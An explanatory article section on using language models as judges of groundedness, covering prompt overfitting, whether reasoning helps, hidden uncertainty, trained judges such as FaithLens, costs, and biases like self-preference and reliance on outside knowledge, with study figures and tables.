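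Small models didn't benefit reliably from the longer instructions. In a pilot test, the F1 score of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.10 with the short prompt to 0.07 with the guidelines and 0.05 with the revised guidelines. The score of the larger Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.21 to 0.26 with the guidelines, then fell to 0.22 with the revised ones.

The same cycle could work for a groundedness judge. If a quarter of its disagreements with the annotators involved rounded numbers, a developer could look up how the annotators treated rounding, add that rule, and rerun the judge on all the examples, including those it had labelled correctly. Grouping the disagreements first matters because a rule for a single odd case is unlikely to help with new answers.

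### When a prompt fits its test examples too well

A developer who keeps revising a prompt against the same labelled examples will eventually overfit, meaning that the prompt becomes tailored to some of those examples' peculiarities. Part of the apparent improvement comes from choosing the prompt with the highest score. If ten rewordings have no real effect, but chance moves each one's measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than the original. Rules written for individual examples can inflate the measured improvement further, because they correct those examples without helping elsewhere.

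*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a second set of examples. It tested whether models write faithfully from data that contradicts what they learned in training. The models received short database entries in the form "subject, relation, object", some deliberately false, and had to express them as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Judges rated faithfulness from 1 to 5. The scale also penalises omissions and sentences in the wrong language, so it is stricter than groundedness alone.

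Four of the researchers wrote shared guidelines and rated 540 sentences. They discussed each unclear case, added their decision to the guidelines, and rechecked all the ratings at the end. They then repeatedly adjusted the prompt for the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to follow the guidelines and match the ratings.

The finished prompt is several pages long and has many rules for borderline cases. For example, the judge must treat the data as true even if it is absurd, accept "X is in Y" where the data gives Y as X's country, and accept translated names. One of the prompt's eight worked examples gives full marks to a sentence that describes Hrubý Jeseník as a river, because the data implies that it is one, although it is really a mountain range. The prompt still has gaps, such as the lack of a rule on rounding, even though the models that wrote the sentences were told to preserve numbers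 exactly.

After the prompt was final, the team rated another 108 sentences and tested five judges on both sets. The table gives weighted kappa, here with squared penalties, and the share of ratings that matched exactly.

| Judge | Kappa, tuning set (540) | Kappa, new set (108) | Exact matches, tuning → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% → 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% → 69.4% |
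| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% → 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% → 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% → 48.1% |

Agreement fell sharply only for DeepSeek, the judge whose mistakes had guided the revisions. Kochelka and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. The prompt wasn't tuned to the other four judges' mistakes on either set. Kimi's stable score therefore shows that the finished prompt also worked on new examples with a judge that wasn't used to tune it, not that Kimi resists overfitting.

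Chance may explain some of DeepSeek's fall. With 108 examples, the drop in exact matches could easily be luck. The larger drop in kappa suggests that DeepSeek made more errors of several points, but a few such errors can move kappa a lot in a small set. Ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek's kappa changed by only 0.024 when the researchers ran the same prompt twice on the tuning set.

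DeepSeek may also have been at a disadvantage compared with the other judges. To get a mixture of good and bad sentences, the team chose both sets partly by the scores DeepSeek had given with an early prompt. This probably brought in an unusual number of good sentences that DeepSeek had wrongly marked down. It could explain some of DeepSeek's low agreement on both sets, but not why its agreement fell from one set to the other.

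The choice of judge affected the answer to the study's main question. The two judges scored the same sentences, but false input data lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points in DeepSeek's scores and by 0.049 in Kimi's. With DeepSeek alone, the team might have concluded that models have considerable trouble writing faithfully from false data. To avoid such a mistake, it is well worth keeping a second set of labelled examples unused until the prompt is final.

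### The right average from the wrong scores

A shared rubric can bring the judge's average close to the human one without making its individual scores reliable. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 and three human raters scored groundedness with the same rubric, which lowered the score of answers that went beyond the retrieved text. The judge's prompt also included three scored examples. GPT-5.4's average was close to the human one (1.667 against 1.632, out of 2), but its weighted kappa was only 0.40.

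The judge gave 28 of the 39 answers the same score as the human consensus. The averages are close because some of the other 11 scores were too high and others were too low. For example, if six were one point too high and five were one point too low, the total would be off by one point and the average by less than 0.03.

The three human raters' kappa with one another averaged 0.87, and all three gave the same score to 35 of the 39 answers. The judge scored the same answers, so its lower agreement with the raters can't be explained by most answers being well grounded, although that can lower kappa. The raters evidently shared an understanding of the rubric that its text and three examples did not fully convey to GPT-5.4. The study didn't test a prompt without the rubric, so the judge might have done even worse without it.

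Kappa is imprecise with 39 answers, but a second test gave nearly the same result. The team scored answers from a full-precision version of the chatbot's model, and GPT-5.4's judgments matched the human annotators' on 29 of 39, with a kappa of 0.39.

A developer can't count on the errors cancelling out for another system or criterion. When the same judge scored the correctness of the chatbot's answers, it erred more often by scoring too high, and its average score was 1.442, compared with 1.240 from people.

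## Whether reasoning still helps when criteria are clear and judges reason by default

Many judges now reason by default, so asking them to think step by step may add nothing. Their prompts also often define "grounded" clearly, which leaves less for the judge to work out. The best evidence on whether reasoning still helps comes from tests that switch it on and off in the same model. Google's second round of judge tests for FACTS Grounding shows how much the prompt still affects a reasoning model's judgments.

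### FACTS Grounding v2

The second version of the benchmark, which Google described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* in December 2025, kept the questions and documents but replaced the judges. To choose new judges, the researchers tested several models on 320 labelled responses, using the first version's prompt (v1) and a new one (v2). They call v2 "slightly modified" but don't print it. They also don't say which template "v1" refers to, although the first version used one for Claude and another for Gemini and GPT-4o.

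The published scores fit 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses, so the printed class ratio of 79:19 is probably a typo for 79:21. This table converts the scores into counts and adds balanced accuracy. GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models are reasoning models.

| Judge | v1: errors caught, false alarms | v2: errors caught, false alarms | Macro-F1, v1 → v2 | Balanced accuracy, v1 → v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
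| GPT-5 | 19, 18 | 46, 69 | 61.8 → 65.2 | 60.4 → 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26, 32 | 33, 42 | 63.4 → 65.3 | 62.8 → 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23, 19 | 31, 42 | 64.9 → 64.1 | 63.1 → 64.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23, 24 | 7, 13 | 63.4 → 51.3 | 62.1 → 52.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10, 3 | 12, 17 | 56.9 → 55.7 | 56.8 → 55.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20, 29 | not tested | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19, 54 | not tested | 53.2 | 53.3 |

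The original table lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with v1 twice, the second time with a macro-F1 of only 54.8. One of the two rows is probably mislabeled. If it is the row with the higher score, v2 helped this judge much more than the table above suggests.

With the v1 prompt, the three reasoning models caught between 19 and 26 of the 68 ungrounded responses, about as many as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so reasoning by default did not make the models less lenient than earlier judges.

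With v2, GPT-5 caught 27 more errors and raised 51 more false alarms. That is 1.9 false alarms per extra error caught, well below the 3.7 at which balanced accuracy would stop rising on this set. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient with v2 and missed 61 of the 68 errors. As in the first version, the best prompt depended on the judge.

Google chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both with v2, because they had the highest macro-F1. Their margin over Gemini 2.5 Pro with v1 was less than half a point, too small to mean much with 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 with v2 clearly had the highest balanced accuracy.

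GPT-5's macro-F1 of 65.2 can't be compared with the 69.7 that GPT-4o reached in the first version, because the two tests used different responses. On the new ones, GPT-4o scored only 59.7. The higher share of ungrounded responses can't explain this drop, since GPT-4o would have scored about 72.6 on the new mix if its error rates had stayed the same. Instead, GPT-4o missed 71% of errors, up from 32%. The new responses may contain subtler errors, the annotators may have been stricter, or "v1" may mean a different template for this judge.

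### The same model with reasoning on and off

GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning, so a fairer test runs one model in two modes. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a thinking mode. The test used eleven datasets from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source documents and human labels, and one dataset of claims that require several facts. Seo and colleagues had cleaned the labels.

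IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, released in April 2026, is a small judge that also has both modes. Its two prompts contain the same definition of groundedness and no labelled examples. One tells the judge to reason through the evidence step by step, and the other tells it to score immediately. IBM tested it on the same eleven datasets, apparently with the original labels.

The table gives scores for seven of the datasets, first without thinking and then with it. DeepSeek's scores are macro-F1 and Granite's are balanced accuracy, so only the changes are comparable between the two models.

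| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Granite Guardian 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 75.5 → 86.8 | 59.8 → 60.6 |
| XSum summaries | 65.5 → 76.8 | 76.3 → 76.5 |
| Interview summaries (TofuEval) | 65.5 → 83.5 | 73.7 → 73.0 |
| Meeting summaries (TofuEval) | 82.9 → 91.4 | 76.7 → 79.5 |
| RAGTruth | 80.8 → 85.9 | 83.4 → 84.1 |
| Claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) | 72.7 → 81.8 | 78.3 → 76.7 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 87.9 → 88.0 | 74.9 → 75.2 |
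| **Average of all datasets** | 76.8 → 84.4 | 76.0 → 76.4 |

Thinking raised DeepSeek's score on all twelve datasets but barely changed Granite's average. The previous version of Granite also gained only 0.4 points, and its changes on individual datasets look like noise. On the meeting summaries, for example, thinking lowered the older version's score by 2.6 points but raised the newer one's by 2.8.

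Training is the most likely reason for the different results. IBM trained Granite to make this kind of judgement with or without written reasoning, so it may have learned to compare texts without writing out the steps. DeepSeek is a general model and may need to write them out. Cleaner labels probably explain only a little of the difference. Seo and colleagues found that 6.6% of the original labels were wrong, and random errors at that rate would only shrink a gain of 7.6 points to about 6.6 points. However, they also removed ambiguous examples, and reasoning may help less on those.

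Neither test shows what happens when a prompt asks a reasoning model to reason more. The closest evidence comes from Si and colleagues. To get explanations from their comparison judges, they changed the prompts so that each judge gave an explanation before its label. They report that this had "little to no effect" on the predictions, but give no figures. The judges included OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.2, as well as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason by default.

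A reasoning model isn't always the better judge. In the same study, GPT-4.1, which answers directly, averaged 83.0, slightly above o3's 82.1. Similarly, o3-mini averaged a little less than GPT-4o with each of the general prompts that Tamber and colleagues tested.

Some models also let the user set how much they reason. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium effort in ten reasoning models. The models judged whether answers to difficult exam questions matched the known correct answers. Changing the effort moved accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and reversed 2% of the verdicts.

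This test was easy and measured a skill other than faithfulness. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and agreement among them determined 553 of the 600 labels. But Kochelka and colleagues, who did test faithfulness, also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people more on the study's first set of sentences and slightly less on the second.

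The level of detail in the prompt affected Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges more than the effort setting did. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of the judges' mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. The longest prompt added rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure at once, so any of these could have made the judges stricter.

### What clear criteria leave for reasoning to do

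Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested written criteria and reasoning in every combination. GPT-4o scored answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained a reference answer and criteria written for each task, and they also tested prompts with one or both removed. Each cell in the table gives two correlations with human scores, the first without chain-of-thought reasoning and the second with it. "One score" is the model's most likely output, and "average of five" is the mean of five sampled scores.

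| Prompt includes | One score | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | 0.636, 0.635 | 0.664, 0.666 |
| Model answer only | 0.507, 0.571 | 0.570, 0.591 |
| Criteria only | 0.612, 0.614 | 0.641, 0.638 |
| Neither | 0.378, 0.466 | 0.422, 0.487 |

Reasoning made almost no difference when the prompt included criteria. It helped when the prompt had none, perhaps because the judge could work out in writing what a good answer would need, but adding the criteria helped considerably more. A judge given only the model answer improved from 0.507 to 0.571 with reasoning, and to 0.636 with the criteria instead.

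These tasks did not test groundedness, and criteria written for one task are more specific than a general rule about support. A groundedness judge with a one-sentence definition may fall between the first two rows, because it always has a text to compare the answer with. Reasoning also made GPT-4o's repeated scores much more consistent, which these correlations don't measure. On a second benchmark, built around misleading answers, Krippendorff's alpha for those scores was 0.869 with reasoning and 0.647 without when GPT-4o had criteria but no model answer.

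In another comparison, the more useful addition depended on the task. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses. The following table gives the accuracy of the largest, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Type of task | Plain prompt | With a rubric | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |
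| Difficult chat questions | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |

Thinking helped most in maths and code, where the judge has to check the steps of an answer, and the rubric helped most in safety, where the right choice depends on a policy about which requests to refuse. This fits the earlier prediction that reasoning helps when a judge compares carelessly and guidelines help when it applies the wrong standard. Both problems arise in checking groundedness. The study doesn't report results for a rubric and thinking together.

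### How reasoning can help or mislead a judge

Written reasoning can bring together facts that are far apart in a passage. Suppose an answer states that painters finished repainting the Forth Bridge 121 years after it opened. In separate sentences, the passage gives 1890 as the year the bridge opened and 2011 as the year the repainting ended. A judge that writes down both dates and subtracts can confirm the claim, while one that answers immediately has to do the same without writing anything down.

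DeepSeek's results partly fit this explanation. Thinking added 0.1 points on FactCheck-GPT, whose answers were already split into small, self-contained facts, and 18 points on the interview summaries. But it added only 3.3 points on HoVer, the dataset designed to require several facts, where the explanation predicts a large gain.

Reasoning also gives a judge more chances to bring in information that isn't in the passage. Suppose the answer says the bridge carries commuters between Edinburgh and Fife. The judge might write that the Firth of Forth separates Edinburgh from Fife, that trains there carry commuters, and that the claim is therefore supported. Each step is reasonable, but the passage mentions neither Fife nor commuters. Once the judge has written such an argument, its verdict is likely to follow it.

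*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning as they chose between two responses. Reasoning helped when a judgement required explicit checking, and made little difference when the right choice was obvious. In some cases it did harm, because the judge widened the question and considered irrelevant points.

*HalluWorld* (2026) found a similar split in models that answered questions instead of judging answers. Extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions whose answers were in the supplied context, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions that required imagining what would happen next. Checking an answer against a passage is closer to the first kind of question, so reasoning should usually help as long as the judge relies only on the passage.

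### The doubt that a single verdict hides

Before a language model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the program always takes the likeliest word, a judge that gives "grounded" 60% and "ungrounded" 40% outputs "grounded", just as it would if it gave "grounded" 99%.

If the probabilities are accurate, 40 of every 100 such answers are ungrounded. All 100 would pass under the written verdicts, whereas averaging the probabilities would give the correct grounded share of 60%. A developer who kept the probabilities could also send every answer below, say, 80% to a person for review.

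Reasoning can hide this doubt even from someone who reads the probabilities. Suppose the judge writes an argument first, and in six runs out of ten it argues that the answer is grounded. The probability of "grounded" might then be 97% in those six runs and 3% in the other four. Every run looks confident, but the average over all ten is (6 × 0.97 + 4 × 0.03) / 10 = 0.594, close to the original 60%.

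Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much a judge's distribution over scores narrows when it reasons first. They had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation beforehand, and recorded the probability of each score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it.

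They then tested how often the scores identified the response people preferred, so this experiment did not measure groundedness either. The explanation's effect depended on how they used the probabilities.

| Judge and score used | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, average score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
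| Llama 3.1 8B, average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

For GPT-4o, the explanation helped slightly when the researchers used only the most likely score and hurt slightly when they used the average. The explanation hurt the smaller Llama model more. But when that model had to choose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, the explanation raised its accuracy, so small models sometimes need the written steps.

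A narrower spread is a problem if reasoning has made the judge as sure of its wrong verdicts as of its right ones, rather than settling its doubts correctly. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports such a case in models that answer questions about images. Without thinking, uncertainty in the answer separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.899. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer.) In the thinking version, the AUROC was 0.492, no better than guessing. Uncertainty within the reasoning still helped identify errors, with an AUROC of 0.786, as did the length of the reasoning, at 0.776.

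Thinking also helped Qwen3 models detect more hallucinations and answer "uncertain" less often in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026). That task is broader than judging groundedness because the detector may use its own knowledge.

Sampling several verdicts and averaging them recovers some of the lost information, even if the provider doesn't reveal probabilities. Averaging five scores takes five requests instead of one, but in the experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues it improved the correlation in every row of the table, with or without reasoning.

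### FaithLens, a judge trained to explain itself

A developer can also train a judge to reason about groundedness instead of asking for it in the prompt. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens from Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek-V3.2 generated reasoning, an explanation and a label for each pair of document and claim. The researchers then dropped examples with a wrong label, examples whose explanation did not make the original Llama model more confident in the right label, and examples that were no help with at least half of a varied set of test cases.

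The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which FaithLens tried out answers and received one reward for the correct label, one for the required format, and one if its explanation enabled an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to reach the correct label. FaithLens always writes its reasoning and explanation before its label.

Training raised the average macro-F1 across the twelve datasets from 56.3 to 86.4, slightly above GPT-5.2 (86.1). Removing the reward for explanations lowered the score by only 0.7 points, whereas removing the data filtering lowered it by 5.2. Filtering the training examples therefore improved the verdicts much more than rewarding good explanations did.

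That reward mainly improved the explanations, whose quality score from GPT-4.1 rose from 84.7 to 90.4. People who compared 120 explanations by FaithLens and GPT-4o preferred FaithLens's more often for helpfulness and informativeness, and GPT-4o's more often for readability. But GPT-4.1 scored only explanations of correct verdicts, so the result doesn't show how convincing FaithLens is when it is wrong. The reward may also have a loophole, because an explanation that only states the right verdict could help the untrained model as much as one that cites the evidence.

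Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained a smaller judge on reasoning written by a larger model and got a more modest gain. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 75.7%, compared with 73.8% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, which also used its thinking mode. Qwen3-4B already reasoned well enough to do most of the task, so it had less room to improve than Llama.

### What reasoning costs

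Si and colleagues also report what it cost to check about 1,200 claims with each judge. The prices are from 2025, but they show that a judge's cost is a poor guide to its quality.

| Judge | Cost | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | $0.10 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | $0.80 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | $1.20 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | $7.30 | 76.1 |
| o3 | $8.80 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | $11.40 | 83.0 |
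| GPT-5.2 | $15.30 | 86.1 |
| o1 | $140.60 | 76.8 |

Thinking raised DeepSeek's cost by 50% and brought its score close to GPT-5.2's, at less than a tenth of GPT-5.2's price. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 cost 19 times as much as GPT-4o and scored almost the same. The cost given for FaithLens covers only the rented hardware that ran it, not its training.

Reasoning adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a judgment when the source passage is longer, because the judge has to read the passage either way. Suppose a written token costs four times as much as one the judge reads, the answer and instructions take 500 tokens, and reasoning adds 500 written tokens to a very short verdict. Reasoning then costs as much as reading 2,000 more tokens. This nearly quadruples the total cost for a 200-token passage. It adds about two-thirds for a passage of 2,500 tokens, the average length in FACTS Grounding,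 and only about 7% for one of 30,000 tokens.

Labelled examples can require more computation than reasoning, since the judge has to process them again with every request. In the test by Jayarao and colleagues, reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as the plain prompt for the 4-billion-parameter model, while seven examples took 7 to 9 times as much and usually helped less.

A developer can also pay for reasoning on only some answers. In their study of Qwen3 judges, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide, within a total budget, whether the judge should reason about each item. This can save money because the judge often gives the same verdict with or without reasoning. Reasoning can improve accuracy only on items where the two verdicts differ, and the possible gain was smaller for larger models, whose direct answers were already better.

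## Biases that a better prompt may not remove

Some of a judge's errors depend on things that should have no effect on the verdict, such as which model wrote the answer or whether a claim is true in the world. Better instructions can make a judge compare the answer with the source passage more carefully, but they may not remove these influences. Much of the research on such biases concerns judgments of correctness or general quality, so their size in groundedness judging is often uncertain.

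### Which biases change a ranking

Suppose people would find 82% of system A's answers grounded, 80% of B's and 75% of C's. One judge scores every system ten points too low. Another judge is accurate for A and C but runs on the same model as B and scores B four points too high.

| System | People | Harsh judge | Judge that favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 72% | 82% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 84% |
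| C | 75% | 65% | 75% |

The harsh judge gets every percentage wrong but ranks the systems correctly, so it is the better judge for choosing a system. The judge that favours B puts the wrong system first, but it gets two of the three percentages right and is better for checking whether C meets a target of 70%.

On the FACTS leaderboard's public questions, GPT-4o scored the nine models 9 to 21 points lower than Gemini did. This shift barely affected the ranking, since the two judges put 35 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. Agreement on individual answers can still be lower, because a constant shift lowers kappa even when it leaves correlation unchanged.

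### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own model's answers more generously than equally good answers from other models. Jacovi and colleagues found that their three judges rated answers from their own models 3.23% higher on average, but didn't explain how they calculated this figure. A simple comparison of scores could mislead, because some judges are lenient with every model and some models are better than others.

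Their published scores allow a fairer estimate. The three judge models are also on the leaderboard, so each judged itself and the other two. These are the scores on the public questions, with each judge's score for its own model in bold.

| Model that wrote the answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **90.2** | 76.0 | 83.6 |
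| GPT-4o | 86.7 | **71.7** | 79.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | **87.7** |

The bold scores average 83.2 and the others 81.1, a difference of 2.1 points. Every judge and every model has the same weight in both averages, so the judges' general leniency and the models' general quality don't affect the difference. The same calculation for the private questions gives a difference of 1.9 points.

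Individual judges do not favor their own models consistently. On the public questions, Claude ranked its own model first of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. On the private questions, all three ranked it fourth. Each judge used a single prompt, so the leaderboard scores can't show whether a different prompt would have reduced the bias.

Without human labels for these answers, it is hard to tell whether a judge is biased towards its own model's work or recognises real strengths in it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using maths, code and factual questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When only one of the two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was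 justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of the maths comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference, and models trained to reason at length showed the least.

Even a wrong choice of this kind may have nothing to do with authorship, because a judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counted only the difference as self-preference. For example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers to factual questions with a probability of 65.4%, and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 42.1%, which leaves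 23.3 percentage points of self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The tests closest to groundedness used news summaries and reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4 chose its own inferior CNN/Daily Mail summaries 49% of the time but other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time, the opposite of self-preference. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, as did both models on XSum. The summary tests used only 59 to 173 summaries each, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better overall, so they are weak evidence about faithfulness in particular. On the reading-comprehension questions, one of three judges still showed a clear self-preference of 6.5 points.

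With the control in place, reasoning no longer had a consistent effect, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned first. The reduction that Chen and colleagues found may therefore come partly from judging hard questions better in general. Neither study compared prompts with and without detailed guidelines.

### Panels of judges

Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of self-preference. If each judge adds two points to its own company's model, averaging over three judges cuts that bonus to about 0.7 points. But a model from a company with no judge on the panel gets no bonus, which matters when scores are close. In the final FACTS scores, third, fourth and fifth place were 0.6 points apart. All three models came from companies with a judge on the panel, so their bonuses roughly cancelled out, but a competing model from a company without a judge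 would have been at a small disadvantage.

A panel also corrects ordinary mistakes if its members make different ones. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of answers and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes fall on answers that all three get wrong, the figure rises to 13.1%. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 20%.

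Mixing weak judges with a strong one can also make the result worse. On FaithBench, a majority vote scored lower than o3-mini-high alone. The voting rule matters too. Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer as unhelpful only if all three judges agreed, which protects good answers from a single judge's false alarm but keeps an unhelpful answer if even one judge passes it.

Another option is to judge with a family of models that none of the systems under test use. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that the bias may persist, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Models with similar training data may also have learned the same facts, so a panel of judges offers little protection against mistakes caused by outside knowledge.

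### Outside knowledge

Outside knowledge can mislead a judge in two ways. It may lead the judge to pass the UNESCO claim about the Forth Bridge because the claim is true, which favours systems that pad their answers with true background facts. It may also lead the judge to reject an answer that repeats a misprint in the passage because the answer is false, which penalises systems that follow an unusual source faithfully.

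Some prompts explicitly allow outside knowledge. The judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of self-preference, lets an answer use the model's own knowledge if the task doesn't require grounding in the context. A judge given such a rule isn't biased if it accepts the UNESCO claim.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested both mistakes with altered reference answers. For questions from four datasets, they replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, either an answer of the same type from another question or a plausible error written by GPT-5. Thirteen judges then decided whether an answer agreed with the reference they were given. The judges should have passed an answer that repeated the altered reference and failed a true answer that contradicted it.

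This table shows how often six of the judges got each case wrong on general-knowledge questions from NQ-Open, with references taken from other questions.

| Judge | Rejected an answer that matched the reference | Passed a true answer that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 2% | 16% |
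| GPT-5 | 1% | 7% |

With the original references, GPT-4o rejected only about 5% of the matching answers. It mostly erred by rejecting supported answers, whereas Qwen2.5-72B more often passed true answers that it should have failed. On science questions, Qwen2.5-72B did so 77% of the time.

The altered references lowered the judges' accuracy because they conflicted with what the models had learned. When the researchers instead used a judge's own wrong answer to a question as the reference, its accuracy hardly fell. The drop was larger for famous names and facts that never change, presumably because the models had learned them more firmly.

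The researchers also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures below are the percentage points of accuracy lost when altered references replaced the original ones, averaged over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Reference from another question | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
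| Labelled examples with altered references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Chain of thought | 39.3 | 7.6 |

Telling the judge to rely only on the reference removed about a third of the loss when the reference came from another question, but very little when the reference was plausible. Chain of thought nearly halved the loss for plausible references and slightly increased it for the others, which were often absurd. One altered reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected an answer that matched the reference. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had relied on outside knowledge instead of the reference.

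Models trained to reason usually lost far fewer points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight tests. On the NQ-Open questions in the table, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost 7.2 points, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. But the thinking version of the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 40 points on science questions, only slightly less than the ordinary version.

In a check of 50 examples, *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging answers. The paper infers from GPT-5.2's results on other tasks that stronger models may make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 directly as a judge, and their results suggest the opposite.

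A short, deliberately false reference answer is an extreme case, because a real source passage is seldom so wrong and usually gives the judge more text to rely on. The study by Kochelka and colleagues is closer to groundedness judging, because the judges compared sentences with database entries, some of them false, and the prompt did not identify the false ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi K3 gave higher scores than the human raters for all types of data, by 0.35 points for true data, 0.25 for fictional data and 0.16 for false data.

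Kimi's scores therefore favored sentences based on true data over those based on false data by 0.19 points. That is almost four times the 0.049-point penalty its scores showed for false data in the full experiment, so the whole penalty could come from the judge rather than from the models that wrote the sentences.

Outside knowledge may not explain why Kimi scored some sentences more generously than others, however. When the researchers asked Kimi to classify the sentences, it labelled 44% of those based on true data as counterfactual. It also lowered its scores for the sentences it labelled counterfactual by less than people did. The data concerned local Czech and Slovak facts, about which the model may have had little information. Another possible cause is that false data often combines names and relations in ways that are awkward to put into a sentence.

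The researchers also tried telling the judge whether the data was true, fictional or false. DeepSeek then raised its scores by 0.148 points on average, and by about 0.25 for false data. Its agreement with people fell by 0.093 in weighted kappa, about four times as much as when the researchers reran the original prompt. This information seems to have made DeepSeek too forgiving. Kimi's scores changed little more than they did in a repeated run.

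### Length, wording and visible reasoning

Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, cite three 2026 studies of how superficial features affect model judges. According to their summary, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, by Yu and colleagues, found that longer passages and superficial word matches raise relevance scores. Relevance differs from support, but ChatGPT's apparent reliance on word overlap suggests that shared words can also mislead a model judging support.

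Length bias is harder to assess, because longer answers contain more real errors and also lead to more false alarms. A developer could separate these effects by comparing false-alarm rates for short and long answers that people have labelled as grounded.

In other kinds of judging, longer answers may gain an advantage. Tran and colleagues ranked report-writing systems by the number of characters in their reports and compared the result with a human ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.22, against −0.14 for a random order and 0.56 for a small classifier that checked whether citations supported the text. A judge that favoured long reports would agree with people slightly more than a random order would, so a developer who looked only at the ranking might not notice the bias.

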